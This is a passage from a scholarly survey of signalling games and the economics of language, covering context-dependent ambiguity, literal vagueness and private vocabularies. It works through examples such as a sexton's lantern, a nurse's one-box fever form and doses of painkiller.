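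The rule agrees with a result from information theory. Witsenhausen (1976), in *The zero-error side information problem and chromatic numbers*, considered a transmitter who has to send the value of one variable to a receiver who already knows a related one, the side information. The aim is to use as few signals as possible without the receiver ever making a mistake. Witsenhausen calls the problem trivial if the transmitter also knows the side information. If not, it is equivalent to finding a chromatic number. *Entanglement-assisted zero-error source-channel coding* (2013) explains that the equivalence runs both ways, because a code for a single use defines a colouring and a colouring solves a single instance of the problem. A sender who sees the context but keeps her meanings fixed is in the same position as a transmitter who can't see it.

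Witsenhausen adds that a sender who does not know the context may need fewer messages if it encodes several rounds together. For example, suppose five features are numbered 0 to 4 around a ring, and each context leaves two neighbours possible. Fixed meanings require three messages per round, so encoding two rounds separately requires 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. But if the features in the two rounds are i and j, the sender can send just the remainder when j − 2i is divided by 5. The two contexts leave the receiver with four possible pairs of features, and each pair gives a different remainder, so five messages are enough for both rounds. A sender who knows both contexts needs only four. In the lantern example, encoding two nights together does not reduce the number of messages, because the receiver might confuse any two movements.

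The features' probabilities do not affect these numbers. *On the Additivity of Optimal Rates for Independent Zero-Error Source and Channel Problems* (2024) makes this point for codes of fixed length. Probabilities do matter if the players can tolerate mistakes. When the three contexts in the lantern example are not equally likely, the best fixed code uses one signal for the two movements that are both possible only in the rarest context, and it fails on half of the nights when that context occurs. If that context occurs one night in a hundred, letting meanings vary with context raises the success rate by only half a percentage point.

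### When the receiver may have missed the context

People often rely on a context that the listener turns out not to know. In Suzuki (2023), *Endogenous Ambiguity and Rational Miscommunication*, the sender has a message for every combination of feature and context, but some messages take more effort than others. The sender doesn't know whether the receiver has missed the context.

Each feature, which Suzuki calls a state, has one right action. The sender gets v if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise, in either case minus the cost of her message, which is less than v. The receiver gets V for the right action and has no message cost. He learns a set of contexts that includes the true one. This set can range from the true context alone to all the contexts, in which case he has learned nothing.

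Suzuki sorts messages into three kinds.

- A precise message refers to the same feature in every context where the sender uses it.
- An ambiguous message never refers to more than one feature in a given context, but refers to different features in different contexts.
- A coarse message refers to more than one feature in at least one context.

An equilibrium exhibits miscommunication if the receiver sometimes chooses the wrong action. Precise messages never cause this. The sender can always avoid miscommunication by using the same code in every context, with the cheapest message for the most likely feature, the next cheapest for the next most likely, and so on. Suzuki asks when the sender's best equilibrium involves miscommunication.

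In one of his examples, Ken is a doctor who may or may not speak English. If Ken lives in the United States, "Ken has an MD" suggests that he speaks English, because the speaker would have mentioned it if he didn't. If Ken lives in Japan, the same sentence suggests that he doesn't.

The numbers in one of Suzuki's examples fit this story. Suppose Ken is equally likely to live in either country, and his English is what one would expect from his country with probability .9. Adding a remark about his English lowers the speaker's payoff by half of v, while the short sentence doesn't lower it at all. If v is 1, the speaker's payoff in the safe code is .75, because she uses the short sentence whenever Ken speaks English and adds a remark when he doesn't.

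She could instead use the short sentence whenever Ken is as expected and add a remark only when he isn't. This makes the short sentence ambiguous. Listeners who don't know where Ken lives find both readings equally likely, so say they assume that he speaks English. They are then wrong whenever he lives in Japan and doesn't. If ρ is the probability that the listener knows the country, the speaker's payoff is

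1 − .45(1 − ρ) − .05 = .5 + .45ρ,

where .45(1 − ρ) is the probability of a misunderstanding and .05 is the average cost of the remarks.

| Listener knows the country | Payoff, safe code | Payoff, ambiguous code | Misunderstandings under the better code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | .75 | .905 | 4.5% |
| 70% | .75 | .815 | 13.5% |
| 60% | .75 | .770 | 18% |
| 50% | .75 | .725 | none |

As the listener's knowledge gets worse, misunderstandings become more common until ρ falls to about .56. The speaker then switches to the safe code, and the misunderstandings disappear. Suzuki puts this threshold at .5 for the same costs, which seems too low. The ambiguous code is an equilibrium above .5, but for it to do better than the safe code, ρ must also exceed 1 − β(2λ − 1)/λ, where β is the cost of a remark as a share of v and λ is the probability that Ken is as expected. This bound approaches .5 only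 as λ approaches 1.

Suzuki's general results explain the pattern. If all messages cost the same, the sender gains nothing by reusing one, so she uses only precise messages. She also does so if the receiver is too likely to have missed the context. Let c̄ be the highest message cost she would incur if she gave every combination of feature and context its own message, using the cheapest messages available. A receiver who doesn't know the context can respond to an imprecise message with only one action, which is wrong for some of the features the message covers. If the probability that he doesn't know the context is greater than c̄/v in every context, the expected loss for those features exceeds the cost of a separate message.

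Ambiguity is useful under the opposite conditions. If some messages take more effort to send than others, and the context changes which of two features is more likely, then every equilibrium that is best for the sender involves some miscommunication, as long as the receiver is sufficiently likely to know the context. The change in ranking matters because the sender saves effort by using the easier message for whichever feature is more likely in the current context. If the same feature were always more likely, it could keep the easier message in every context.

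Coarse messages appear only when the context is less well shared. Suppose that Ken lives in the United States with probability .6, that saying he speaks English costs .8, and that saying he doesn't speak it still costs .5. If ρ is between about .56 and .75, the best code uses the short sentence for everyone except doctors in the United States who don't speak English. The short sentence therefore means that Ken speaks English if he is in the United States, but conveys nothing about his English if he is in Japan. Alice's "It was interesting" likewise covers three of four cells, and Suzuki mentions "interesting" as a word that is informative in one context and merely polite in another.

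Suzuki calls such a message vague, because a doctor in Japan who doesn't speak English is a borderline case for a listener who doesn't know the country. He presents it as a case where an efficient equilibrium produces vague language, which Lipman found hard to explain. But the sender follows a pure strategy, so her language is still precise in Lipman's sense. The benefit comes from saving effort, so it can't arise in a model where messages take no effort.

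In this model, only the sender saves effort, but the receiver bears part of the risk. If a correct decision is worth much more to the receiver than to the sender, the receiver may prefer to announce in advance how he will interpret each message. Suzuki shows that under the receiver's best rule, every message the sender uses has the same meaning in all contexts. Suzuki compares this rule with aviation English, in which a pilot must declare an emergency explicitly and can't just say that fuel is running out.

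The case for ambiguity doesn't depend on this unequal split. In *Pragmatic Ambiguity and Rational Miscommunication*, an earlier version (Suzuki, 2021), a long description lowers both players' payoffs equally, and both can misjudge the context. Suzuki finds that if the most likely state changes with the context and both players perceive the context accurately enough, they both prefer some equilibrium with miscommunication to any equilibrium without it. He also finds that a rule requiring more explicit wording for only some states can backfire, because every equilibrium that follows the rule then has misunderstandings.

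The result that ambiguity disappears when the context is poorly shared doesn't apply when there are fewer messages than states, because no code can then identify every state without context. Suppose Revere sees the context with probability r. The code in the lantern table succeeds with probability 2/3 + r/3, and the fixed code with probability 2/3 + r/6. Varying the meaning of the signals with the context is therefore better whenever r > 0.

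This depends on the sexton changing the meanings of his signals as little as possible. He could rotate them, so that the lantern means land at low tide, home when the road is flooded and sea when soldiers are marching out, and the dark belfry means the other possibility each time. This code also works perfectly if Revere always sees the context. But when he misses it, either signal leaves all three movements equally likely, so the overall success rate is 1/3 + 2r/3. The rotating code beats the fixed one only if Revere sees the context more than two thirds of the time.

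### Reusing short words

Suzuki's sender reuses certain messages because they take less effort to send. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that natural languages do this too. They are responding to Noam Chomsky, who cited ambiguity as a reason to doubt that language is well designed for communication.

Their first argument is about how much information words have to carry. The listener's uncertainty about the meaning M is its entropy, H(M) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m), measured in bits. Knowing an informative context C reduces this uncertainty, on average, to H(M | C). An efficient language supplies only the remaining information, so its words are ambiguous to anyone who doesn't know the context. In the lantern example, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, without the context and exactly 1 bit with it, which is as much as one lantern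 can carry.

The argument shows that efficient words look ambiguous out of context, but it doesn't show that their meanings have to vary. In the hotel bell example, if all four drinks are equally common, the context reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1, and fixed meanings are enough, whereas the lantern example needs meanings that vary. The two entropies aren't enough to tell these cases apart, because the difference depends on which features can occur together.

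Piantadosi and colleagues' second argument is about effort. Suppose two meanings rarely occur in the same contexts, and the word for one is easier to say or understand than the word for the other. Using the easier word for both meanings saves effort and hardly ever causes confusion. For example, "run" can refer to a run in baseball or a run in a pair of tights. This argument depends on listeners being able to work out the intended meaning easily, and the information argument depends on speaker and listener having similar expectations. When misunderstandings are dangerous or the channel is noisy, people may accept more effort in exchange for clarity. Pilots say "Alpha" and "Bravo" instead of "A" and "B", although the longer names take more effort.

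If easy words are the ones worth reusing, they should have more meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this on about 65,000 English, 311,000 German and 278,000 Dutch sound forms. For each form, they counted the words that share it, as "we" and "wee" do. Shorter and more frequent forms had more meanings in all three languages, after controlling for the other measures. Forms with more typical sequences of sounds also had more meanings in German and Dutch, but not in English. In a separate test on English nouns, verbs and adjectives, shorter and more frequent words had more dictionary senses.

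The results for frequency are harder to interpret, because a word with more meanings can be used on more occasions. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that this would make frequency rise in proportion to the number of meanings, but it rises faster. Chance could explain part of the result for length, since there are few possible short forms and new short words would often coincide with existing ones. The findings fit the claim that languages reuse easy words, but they don't show that efficiency is the cause.

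### Speakers and listeners with different expectations

If two people had exactly the same expectations, they could number all possible meanings from most to least likely, and the speaker could say only the number. These messages would be extremely brief, but if the listener put one extra meaning at the top of the list, he would misinterpret every number. Juba, Kalai and colleagues, in *Compression without a common prior*, look for a code that stays brief without requiring identical expectations.

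They suppose that the speaker assigns probability p(m) to each meaning, the listener assigns q(m), and neither is ever more than α times the other. Both share a dictionary that gives every meaning one random string of 0s and 1s of each length, so that short strings have many meanings and long ones few. The listener takes a string to have whichever of its meanings he finds most likely. The speaker uses the shortest string for which her intended meaning m is more than α² times as likely, by her own estimate, as any rival m′ with the same string. The listener then always chooses correctly, because

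q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > α·p(m′) ≥ q(m′).

The average length is at most H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits, so doubling the possible disagreement adds 2 bits to this bound. Juba and colleagues also show that no code can guarantee less than H(p) + log₂ α for every p. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (Braverman and Juba, 2018) studies how much longer the messages have to be, including when the listener may occasionally be wrong.

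An unambiguous language can't use context in this way. With a million possible meanings, at least one of them takes about 19 bits on average to express, even in a context where both people are certain that the speaker means it.

The dictionary in this scheme is fixed, and only the speaker's choice of string depends on her expectations. Like Suzuki's speaker, she says more when the listener may not share her view of the context. But she can avoid misunderstandings altogether, because she knows a limit on how far their views can differ and can always use a longer string, an option not available to someone who can only show or hide a lantern.

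### Whether ambiguous codes would evolve

In Lewis's game, evolution tends to favour a separate signal for each state when there are enough signals. Carlos Santana, in *Ambiguity in Cooperative Signaling* (2014), penalises complex signalling strategies and lets the receiver combine the signal with independent information about the state. In his analysis and simulations, evolution then favours ambiguous signalling. As in Suzuki's model, reusing a signal saves effort and the context makes up for the lost information.

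O'Connor (2015), in *Ambiguity Is Kinda Good Sometimes*, argues that if the state space has a realistic structure, using one signal for several states can be worthwhile even when the receiver has no other clue. Such a signal is coarse, like a single word for a range of heights, and its meaning doesn't have to vary with context. She concludes that Santana's models fit some kinds of beneficial ambiguity better and hers fit others.

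When context is available, evolution can lead to more than one kind of code. Mühlenbernd (2020), in *Evolutionary stability of ambiguity in context signaling games*, studies a minimal game with contextual cues and expects perfect signalling (every signal has one meaning), partial ambiguity and full ambiguity to emerge. In *The evolution of ambiguity in sender—receiver signaling games*, ambiguous codes can transmit information perfectly and are evolutionarily stable. In simulations they emerged as often as perfect codes without ambiguity, so a population may use context-dependent signals even when an unambiguous code would have worked just as well.

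## Theory: contexts that change the best action

When only the sender sees the context, the sender can ignore it if it doesn't change the ranking of actions, but ignoring a context that changes the best action leads to mistakes. A sender with few messages may then have to use words that describe only the feature to convey something about the context.

### A form with one box

Suppose a night nurse reports on each patient using a form with a single box, labelled "Fever", which she ticks or leaves blank. The doctor reads the form and decides whether to come. Newborns need him at 38 °C or above, but adults need him only above 40 °C.

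| | Newborn | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Below 38 °C | wait | wait |
| 38 to 40 °C | come | wait |
| Above 40 °C | come | come |

The temperature is the feature and the patient's age is the context. Half of the patients are newborns. In both age groups, a quarter of temperatures are below 38, half are between 38 and 40, and a quarter are above 40.

If the nurse ticks the box at the same temperature for everyone, and the doctor doesn't know the patient's age, he makes the right decision at most three quarters of the time. He can be right about every patient outside the middle band, but only half of those in it. If she instead ticks the box for newborns from 38 °C and for adults above 40 °C, he can come whenever he sees a tick and always be right, without learning the temperature or the age.

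| Who knows the age | Best success rate, fixed cutoff | Best success rate, cutoff varies with age |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/4 | not possible |
| Only the nurse | 3/4 | 1 |
| Only the doctor | 7/8 | not possible |
| Both | 7/8 | 1 |

The nurse's knowledge of the context is enough on its own, whereas in the lantern game the sexton's knowledge was useless unless Revere also had it. If only the doctor knows the age, the nurse can tick the box from 38 °C for everyone. The doctor then visits the newborns with a tick and none of the adults, so he makes mistakes only with adults above 40 °C, who make up one eighth of all patients.

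When only the nurse knows the age, a fixed cutoff isn't an equilibrium. The doctor would come when he sees a tick and wait when he doesn't, so the nurse would do better to leave the box blank for an adult at 39 °C. But when both know the age, ticking the box at 38 °C or above for everyone is an equilibrium. The doctor ignores the box for adults, so the nurse gains nothing by using it differently for them. Giving the doctor more information therefore lets the pair settle on a worse code.

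### What a literally precise message can cover

Lim and Wu study the case in which only the sender knows the context. Under their definition, a language without randomising is literally vague if the sender uses the same message in two states (f, c) and (f′, c′) that differ in both feature and context, but a different message in (f, c′). Alice's answers to "How was my talk?" meet this condition. (Lim and Wu's own check of the example contains a slip. It has Alice offering suggestions when she likes the research and is in a hurry, but by their description she says "It was interesting" then too. Their conclusion is still correct.)

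Their Lemma 1 restates this condition as the rectangle test that the table of Alice's answers failed. A language without randomising is literally precise if and only if, for each message, the states in which the sender uses it are all the combinations of some set of features with some set of contexts.

1. Suppose the language is literally precise, and take any message m. Let F̂ be the features that occur in states where the sender uses m, and let Ĉ be the contexts that occur in them.
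2. Choose any f in F̂ and any c′ in Ĉ. The sender uses m in some state (f, c) and in some state (f′, c′).
3. If f = f′ or c = c′, then (f, c′) is one of those two states. Otherwise the sender must also use m in (f, c′), because a different message there would make the language literally vague.
4. The sender therefore uses m in every combination of F̂ and Ĉ.
5. Conversely, suppose every message covers a product. If the sender uses m in both (f, c) and (f′, c′), the product also contains (f, c′), so she uses m there too. The condition for literal vagueness can't hold.

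With only two messages, the lemma implies that a literally precise sender has to ignore either the context or the feature, because two rectangles can fill a grid only if a single straight cut separates them. The nurse could tick the box by temperature alone or by age alone, but neither rule achieves more than 3/4 if the doctor doesn't know the age.

### When every optimal language is literally vague

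Lim and Wu's Proposition 1 generalises the example to |F| features, |C| contexts, |A| actions and |M| messages, with at least two of each. Suppose there are at least as many actions as messages, and |M| is at most |F||C| − 1, so the sender can't give every state its own message. Then there is a payoff function, shared by both players, for which the sender's language is literally vague in every optimal equilibrium.

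The proof uses any payoff function with three properties, which Lim and Wu label U1 to U3.

- **U1.** Every state has exactly one best action.
- **U2.** The number of actions that are best in some state is exactly |M|.
- **U3.** For at least one of these actions, the states in which it is best do not form a product.

The rest follows quickly.

1. By U1 and U2, the best actions sort the states into |M| groups. The sender can use one message for each group, and the receiver then always chooses correctly.
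2. No pair of strategies can do better, so the receiver must choose correctly in every state in any optimal equilibrium.
3. Two groups can't share a message, because the receiver would sometimes choose wrongly. Each group needs at least one message and there are only |M| of them, so each group gets exactly one.
4. By U3, some message therefore covers a set of states that isn't a product. By Lemma 1, the language is literally vague.

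Lim and Wu don't show that such a payoff function exists, but one is easy to construct. Let one group contain (f, c) and (f′, c′) but not (f, c′), so that it isn't a product. The other |M| − 1 groups split the remaining |F||C| − 2 states, which is possible if |M| ≤ |F||C| − 1. Each group has its own action, worth 1 in that group's states and 0 elsewhere. With |F||C| messages, the sender could name every state separately, and literal vagueness would no longer be necessary because single states are products.

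Proposition 1 concerns *some* payoff functions, not all. If newborns and adults needed the doctor at the same temperature, "Fever" could keep one meaning without causing any mistakes. Under Lipman's theorem, whatever the payoffs, if an optimal language exists, then at least one optimal language involves no randomising. Lim and Wu say that broadening the notion of vagueness reverses Lipman's main result, but the two results are compatible because the optimal languages in Proposition 1 involve no randomising.

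Under U1 and U2 there are fewer messages than states, but enough messages for the actions, so the shortage causes no mistakes. Lim and Wu point out that the players' beliefs don't matter in this case. Even if the nurse and the doctor disagreed about how many patients were newborns, both would prefer the code under which the doctor is always right.

The three properties are sufficient but not necessary. U2 fails in the example of the pharmacist with three drugs and only two signals. The nurse's best code there used one signal for everyone with illness A and for children with B, and the other for adults with B and everyone with C. Neither set is a product, so the best code was literally vague even though the pharmacist sometimes supplied the wrong drug.

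### How often this happens

To see how common such payoff functions are, Lim and Wu count the possibilities when there are two actions and two messages. If each state has one best action, there are 2^(|F||C|) ways of assigning best actions to states, which they call preference profiles. In two of these profiles the same action is always best, so U2 fails. In another 2^|F| + 2^|C| − 4 profiles, the best action depends on the feature alone or on the context alone, so U3 fails. The share of profiles that make every optimal language literally vague is therefore

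(2^(|F||C|) − 2^|F| − 2^|C| + 2) / 2^(|F||C|).

With two features and two contexts, this share is 10/16, or about 63 per cent. In eight of the ten profiles, one action is best in three states and the other in one, as in Alice's table. In the other two, each action is best in two diagonally opposite states. With three features and three contexts, the share is 498/512, or about 97 per cent, and it approaches 1 as the numbers of features and contexts grow. Lim and Wu conclude that the optimal language is very likely to be literally vague when there are many states.

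That conclusion depends on giving every profile equal weight, which amounts to tossing a coin in each state to decide which action is best. Real decisions are usually more orderly. For example, a higher temperature doesn't normally make a visit less urgent. The share falls if we count only orderly profiles.

| Profiles counted | Two features, two contexts | Three features, three contexts |
|---|---|---|
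| All | 10 of 16 (63%) | 498 of 512 (97%) |
| A higher feature never makes coming less appropriate | 4 of 9 (44%) | 54 of 64 (84%) |
| In addition, a greater age never makes coming more appropriate | 2 of 6 (33%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Literal vagueness is still usual in the larger grid, so the result doesn't come only from erratic decisions. A more serious problem is that irrelevant contexts are rare in the count. With three features and three contexts, the context is irrelevant in only 8 of the 512 profiles. In practice, most of what a nurse knows about a patient, such as the room number or blanket colour, doesn't affect whether the doctor should come.

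The count also doesn't measure how much the sender gains. If only one patient in a hundred were a newborn, a nurse who ticked the box above 40 °C for everyone would cause a mistake in only one case in 200. The optimal language would still be literally vague, but its advantage would be barely noticeable. The formula therefore shows that Proposition 1 doesn't depend on a highly unusual payoff function, but it doesn't give the probability that a real speaker needs to use her words differently in different contexts.

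### Is this vagueness?

Lipman anticipated an argument of this kind. Suppose the speaker at the airport knows both Mr. X's height and his weight. The best use of two words might be to divide people into "large" and "small", with no clear boundary for height or for weight taken separately. Lipman replies that such a language is still precise about the combination of height and weight, while real language is not. Lipman also replies that "tall", "thin" and "bald" each seem to concern a single dimension, so an argument that depends on two dimensions can't explain why these words are vague.

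The first reply is correct by Lipman's definition, and Lim and Wu accept it. A doctor who knows the nurse's rule knows which three combinations of temperature and age a tick can refer to. The rule also doesn't produce a sorites paradox, because it has a sharp cutoff at each age. Literal vagueness can explain why the range of a word such as "tall" shifts, but not why its edge is blurred even when everyone knows the context.

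The second reply is less convincing, because whether someone is tall depends on more than height. *Vagueness in Context* (Shapiro 2006) gives the example of a person who is tall compared with male accountants and short compared with professional basketball players. Égré and Spector list this kind of dependence among the standard explanations of vagueness. "Large" can't always mean "larger than 50", because what counts as large depends on the comparison and on what speaker and listener expect. But Shapiro's account also supports Lipman's first reply. He holds that the range of a vague word varies even within a conversation, and that in some cases a competent speaker can either apply the word or withhold it without misusing it or getting the facts wrong. Speakers would still have that choice if the context were fixed.

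In Lim and Wu's own airport example, the context is the speaker's belief about the listener. Alice describes Charlie, an NBA player, to Bob, who has to pick him up. If she believes that Bob knows Charlie's profession, she says "tall" only if Charlie is above 6 foot 10. If she believes that Bob doesn't know, she says it from 6 foot 2 up. Whether her language is vague in Lipman's sense depends on how the theorist describes the state. If the state is Charlie's height alone, Alice seems to choose at random between "tall" and "short" at 6 foot 5. If the state also includes her belief about Bob, her choice follows a fixed rule, and her language is precise in Lipman's sense but literally vague. Some of what looks like randomising in a simple model may therefore be a response to something the model omits.

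Chiba, in *Extensions and Vagueness of Language under Two-Dimensional State Uncertainty*, finds a similar shift when speakers can differ in what they know about how likely the states are. Those who know different things use the same symbol for different ranges of states. Blume and Board describe the general pattern for a speaker whose vocabulary is private. The listener can know exactly which set of states a message refers to but know only imprecisely the part that matters to his decision.

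Lipman is more sympathetic to this idea in his 2025 postscript than in his replies to the height-and-weight argument. He accepts that Blume and Board's listener can interpret the speaker's information about the world only vaguely, because the listener can't separate it from her vocabulary, and he counts their paper among those that have made significant progress. But the doctor can't separate temperature from age either, so it is hard to see why only the listener's case should count as vagueness.

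### Descriptions and recommendations

Suppose the hospital changes the label on the box from "Fever" to "Please come". The nurse ticks it for the same patients as before, and the doctor responds in the same way. But the label now means the same thing at every age. Lim and Wu likewise replace descriptions with instructions in a version of their experimental game, and note that this removes any possibility of literal vagueness.

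Literal vagueness therefore depends both on the sender's strategy and on which part of the state her words are supposed to describe. "Fever" describes temperature, and the temperatures it covers change with age, whereas "please come" is about the best action, which is the same whenever she sends a tick. In Lewis's terms, the indicative meaning of a tick is awkward to state because it covers three combinations of temperature and age, but its imperative meaning is simple.

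The definition also depends less on literal meaning than its name suggests. If the nurse ticked "Fever" for every newborn and no adult, each message would cover a product, and the language would be literally precise, but the doctor would learn nothing about the patient's temperature from a tick. The product test checks only whether the features that a message covers shift between the contexts in which the sender uses it, not whether the message describes the feature that its words name.

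Recommendations can keep constant meanings only if there are at least as many messages as actions the receiver may need to take. Revere might have needed to take any of three actions, but the sexton had only two signals, so the meaning of a signal had to change with the context even if Revere understood it as an instruction. The lantern meant "raise the land alarm" at low tide and "raise the sea alarm" when the road was flooded.

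The sender also has to know the context. Suppose the nurse has only a thermometer reading, while the doctor knows the patient's age. If she recommends a visit at 38 °C or above and he simply obeys, he is right three quarters of the time. If he instead treats her tick as a report that the temperature is at least 38 °C and combines it with the age, he is right seven eighths of the time. Blume and Board mention a relevant distinction from Lewis, that a signal is properly indicative when the receiver has discretion and imperative when the sender does. In this example, whoever knows the patient's age should have the discretion.

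Recommendations work less well when readers of the same message face different decisions. A pharmacist who sends medicine to everyone above 38 °C, whatever their age, would learn too little from "Please come", because the nurse leaves the box blank for an adult at 39 °C. No label would make a single box work perfectly for both readers. Payoffs can also determine which kind of message a sender uses. *Communication frictions and equilibrium pragmatics* (Suzuki, 2025) refers to a model by Joel Sobel in which lying lowers the sender's payoff and messages are sometimes referential (they describe the world) and sometimes conative (they direct the listener).

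### What it costs to name the context

Adding a second box, labelled "Newborn", would tell the doctor the patient's age and give the nurse four possible messages instead of two. But if both boxes have fixed meanings, the success rate rises only from 3/4 to 7/8. The doctor is then in the same position as if he had known the age all along, and a single cutoff for "Fever" still can't suit both ages.

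Four messages are enough if the nurse can choose their boundaries freely: "newborn below 38", "newborn at 38 or above", "adult at 40 or below" and "adult above 40". Each covers a product, so this language is literally precise, and the doctor is always right. The states that require a visit don't form a product, and neither do the other states, so a literally precise language needs at least two messages for each action. If there were k ages, each with a different cutoff, the nurse would need 2k messages instead of two. The cutoffs would divide temperatures into k + 1 bands, so naming every combination of band and age would take k(k + 1) messages.

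Even then, the meaning of a word within a message might shift with the context. The nurse could write "newborn with fever" and "adult with fever", using a cutoff of 38 °C in the first and 40 °C in the second. Lim and Wu's definition applies to whole messages, so this language is literally precise even though "fever" has two cutoffs. The shift is harmless because each message names the context, and the doctor can therefore tell which cutoff applies.

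Speakers don't always have the extra messages. The nurse, for example, can't add a box to the hospital's form. Lim and Wu accept that vagueness would be much less of a problem with an unlimited vocabulary. They also acknowledge that people speak vaguely even when they have plenty of words. They suggest that part of the reason may be the drawbacks and benefits of using particular words, which their model omits.

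In Suzuki's 2025 model, the sender has enough words, but longer descriptions carry a larger payoff penalty for both players. The sender builds descriptions from simple true-or-false statements. For example, "Mike is a game theorist" and "Mike is a poet" can distinguish four kinds of person. N such statements can distinguish up to 2^N states, so including one more yes-or-no fact adds only one statement to a description, even though it may double the number of descriptions the sender needs.

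The nurse can often leave out the patient's age. Suppose nine patients in ten are adults. She can write "39 degrees" for an adult and "39 degrees, newborn" for a newborn, so only one report in ten is longer. The doctor infers that a patient is an adult when the nurse doesn't mention age. Suzuki's receivers reason in the same way, taking each description to refer to the most likely state that fits its conventional meaning. The nurse's difficulty therefore seems to come mainly from the form, since in ordinary speech she could name the exceptional context in a few words.

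Suzuki also includes a naive receiver, who responds only to the conventional meaning of a description. If the penalty for longer descriptions is small enough compared with the chance of meeting such a receiver, the players follow conventional meanings in every efficient equilibrium. Without naive receivers, they could swap the meanings of two contradictory descriptions of equal length and do just as well. These results assume that the sender can describe every state fully, so they don't show what she should do with a single box.

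Literal readers can cause trouble there too, but not always. Suppose the nurse varies her cutoff with age, while the doctor believes that a tick always means "38 °C or above". If he doesn't know the patient's age, a tick still makes him think a visit is probably needed, so he comes, and he is always right. But if he knows that the patient is an adult, he reasons that most adults above 38 °C don't need him, and he stays away. The nurse has already allowed for the patient's age, and the doctor allows for it again. He therefore misses every adult above 40 °C, and would do better if he didn't know the patient's age.

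## Theory: when the listener does not know which words the speaker has

In the models so far, the speaker and listener usually both knew which messages the speaker could use. In practice, the listener often has to guess. A patient who doesn't mention her pain may have very little, or she may not know the word for it in the doctor's language. Blume and Board assume that only the speaker knows her vocabulary, and ask what her messages can mean to the listener.

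### A word that some patients know

The following story illustrates their first example. The dose of painkiller that a patient needs, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The doctor chooses a dose a, and the doctor and patient each lose (a − t)². Every patient can stay silent, and each also knows the word "severe" with probability p. The doctor knows p, but not which patients know the word.

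Patients who know the word use it when t is above some cutoff θ. When the doctor hears it, he gives the average dose needed above the cutoff, a₁ = (1 + θ)/2. Silence can come from two groups. Patients who lack the word make up a share 1 − p of all patients and need 1/2 on average. Patients who know it but are below the cutoff make up a share pθ and need θ/2 on average. The doctor's best response to silence is the weighted average

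a₀ = [(1 − p)/2 + pθ²/2] / [(1 − p) + pθ].

A patient exactly at the cutoff must find the two doses equally good, so 2θ = a₀ + a₁. Substituting for a₀ and a₁ gives 2pθ² + (3 − 4p)θ − 2(1 − p) = 0, which has one positive root:

θ = (4p + √(9 − 8p) − 3) / (4p).

If every patient knows the word, the cutoff is 1/2, as in the earlier problem of dividing a line. The cutoff rises towards 2/3 as fewer patients know the word.

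| Patients who know "severe" | Cutoff | Dose after "severe" | Dose after silence | Best dose for silent patients who know the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | .659 | .829 | .488 | .329 |
| 50% | .618 | .809 | .427 | .309 |
| 90% | .539 | .770 | .309 | .270 |

When half the patients know the word, the doctor gives a silent patient a dose of .427. He would give .309 if he knew that she had the word and .5 if he knew that she lacked it, so his dose is too high for silent patients who know the word and too low for those who don't. He doesn't have this problem when a patient says "severe", because only patients who know the word can say it.

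The expected loss is about .061. It would be .052 if the doctor could tell who knew the word, and .083 if nobody ever spoke, so the pair get about 72 per cent of the possible benefit. Most of this benefit comes from using the word at all, since the loss would rise only to .0625 if patients kept the cutoff at 1/2.

### How a missing word affects the others

Blume and Board say that an equilibrium distorts the indicative meaning of a message if the receiver would want to change his response to it on learning the speaker's vocabulary. They prove that this happens whenever two possible vocabularies differ by exactly one word, and a speaker with the larger vocabulary uses all her words and gets a different action with each. A speaker without the extra word has to use one of her other words in some of the states where she would have used it, so that other word covers more states than it does for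 a speaker with the larger vocabulary. If the receiver's best action is sensitive enough to which states a word covers, as it is with squared loss, no single response is best for both sets of states.

The distortion can disappear if the speaker does not need the missing word. For example, a speaker who lacks one of two synonyms can still get the listener to take any action she might want.

Under common interests, an optimal equilibrium always exists, and in it every speaker uses all the words she has. A speaker who starts using a spare word may make it less precise for others who already use it. But if she uses it only for a small set of states, the receiver only has to adjust his response slightly. That response was already the best one for the other speakers, so changing it slightly barely reduces the payoff from their messages, while the new information brings a larger gain. So if every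 vocabulary that includes silence is possible, every optimal equilibrium has some distortion. In the published version, Blume and Board call the mixing of information about the world with information about vocabulary "indeterminacy of meaning", and conclude that it is optimal.

Each speaker's words still have sharp boundaries, and under the distance-based losses that produced Voronoi languages, they divide the states into convex regions. But these regions differ between speakers, so the states consistent with two different words can overlap for a listener who doesn't know the speaker's vocabulary. "Red" and "burgundy" overlapped like this for the tailor.

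### Why the speaker can't ignore this context

Only the patient knows her vocabulary, and it doesn't affect the dose she needs. But Lipman's theorem about ignoring such contexts doesn't apply, because a patient who needs a dose of .8 can't say "severe" if she doesn't know the word.

Patients with the same need would all send the same message only if those who know the word never used it, which would raise the expected loss from .061 to .083. It is better for patients who know the word to stay silent only in milder cases, while those who lack it always stay silent, although this makes the language literally vague if vocabulary counts as a context.

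The word's meaning varies because some patients lack the word, not because patients choose to use the same words differently. Those patients would use it if they could. Patients who know the word choose a cutoff above 1/2, but only because silent patients receive a higher dose when some of them lack the word. If everyone had the word, there would be no reason for its meaning to vary.

### When the speaker can't predict the response

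An equilibrium distorts imperative meaning if the speaker would want to change her message if she learned how well the listener understands her. Suppose patients know the words "mild", "moderate" and "severe", but half of the doctors can't tell "moderate" from "severe". In the best equilibrium that Blume and Board describe for this case, "mild" covers needs up to about .44, rather than up to 1/3 as it would if every doctor understood all three words.

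"Moderate" leads to a dose of about .58 from a doctor who understands it and .72 from one who doesn't, while "mild" always leads to .22. A patient who needs .42 therefore says "mild" to avoid the risk of getting .72. If she knew her doctor understood "moderate", she would say that instead.

The same game has an equilibrium without this distortion. Patients use "mild" for the middle third of needs, and the other two words for the lowest and highest thirds. A doctor who can't distinguish those two words then gives a dose of 1/2 whatever he hears, and the patient would have no reason to change her message if she learned which kind of doctor she had. But the expected loss is nearly three times as high, so removing the distortion is not a good aim in itself.

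A speaker should use every word she has when only her own vocabulary is in doubt, but when the listener's is in doubt, she may do better to avoid a word that listeners are likely to confuse with others. In Blume and Board's example, almost every listener confuses a fourth word with one of three useful ones, and the speaker can't tell which. If other kinds of confusion are rare enough, she never uses the fourth word in an optimal equilibrium.

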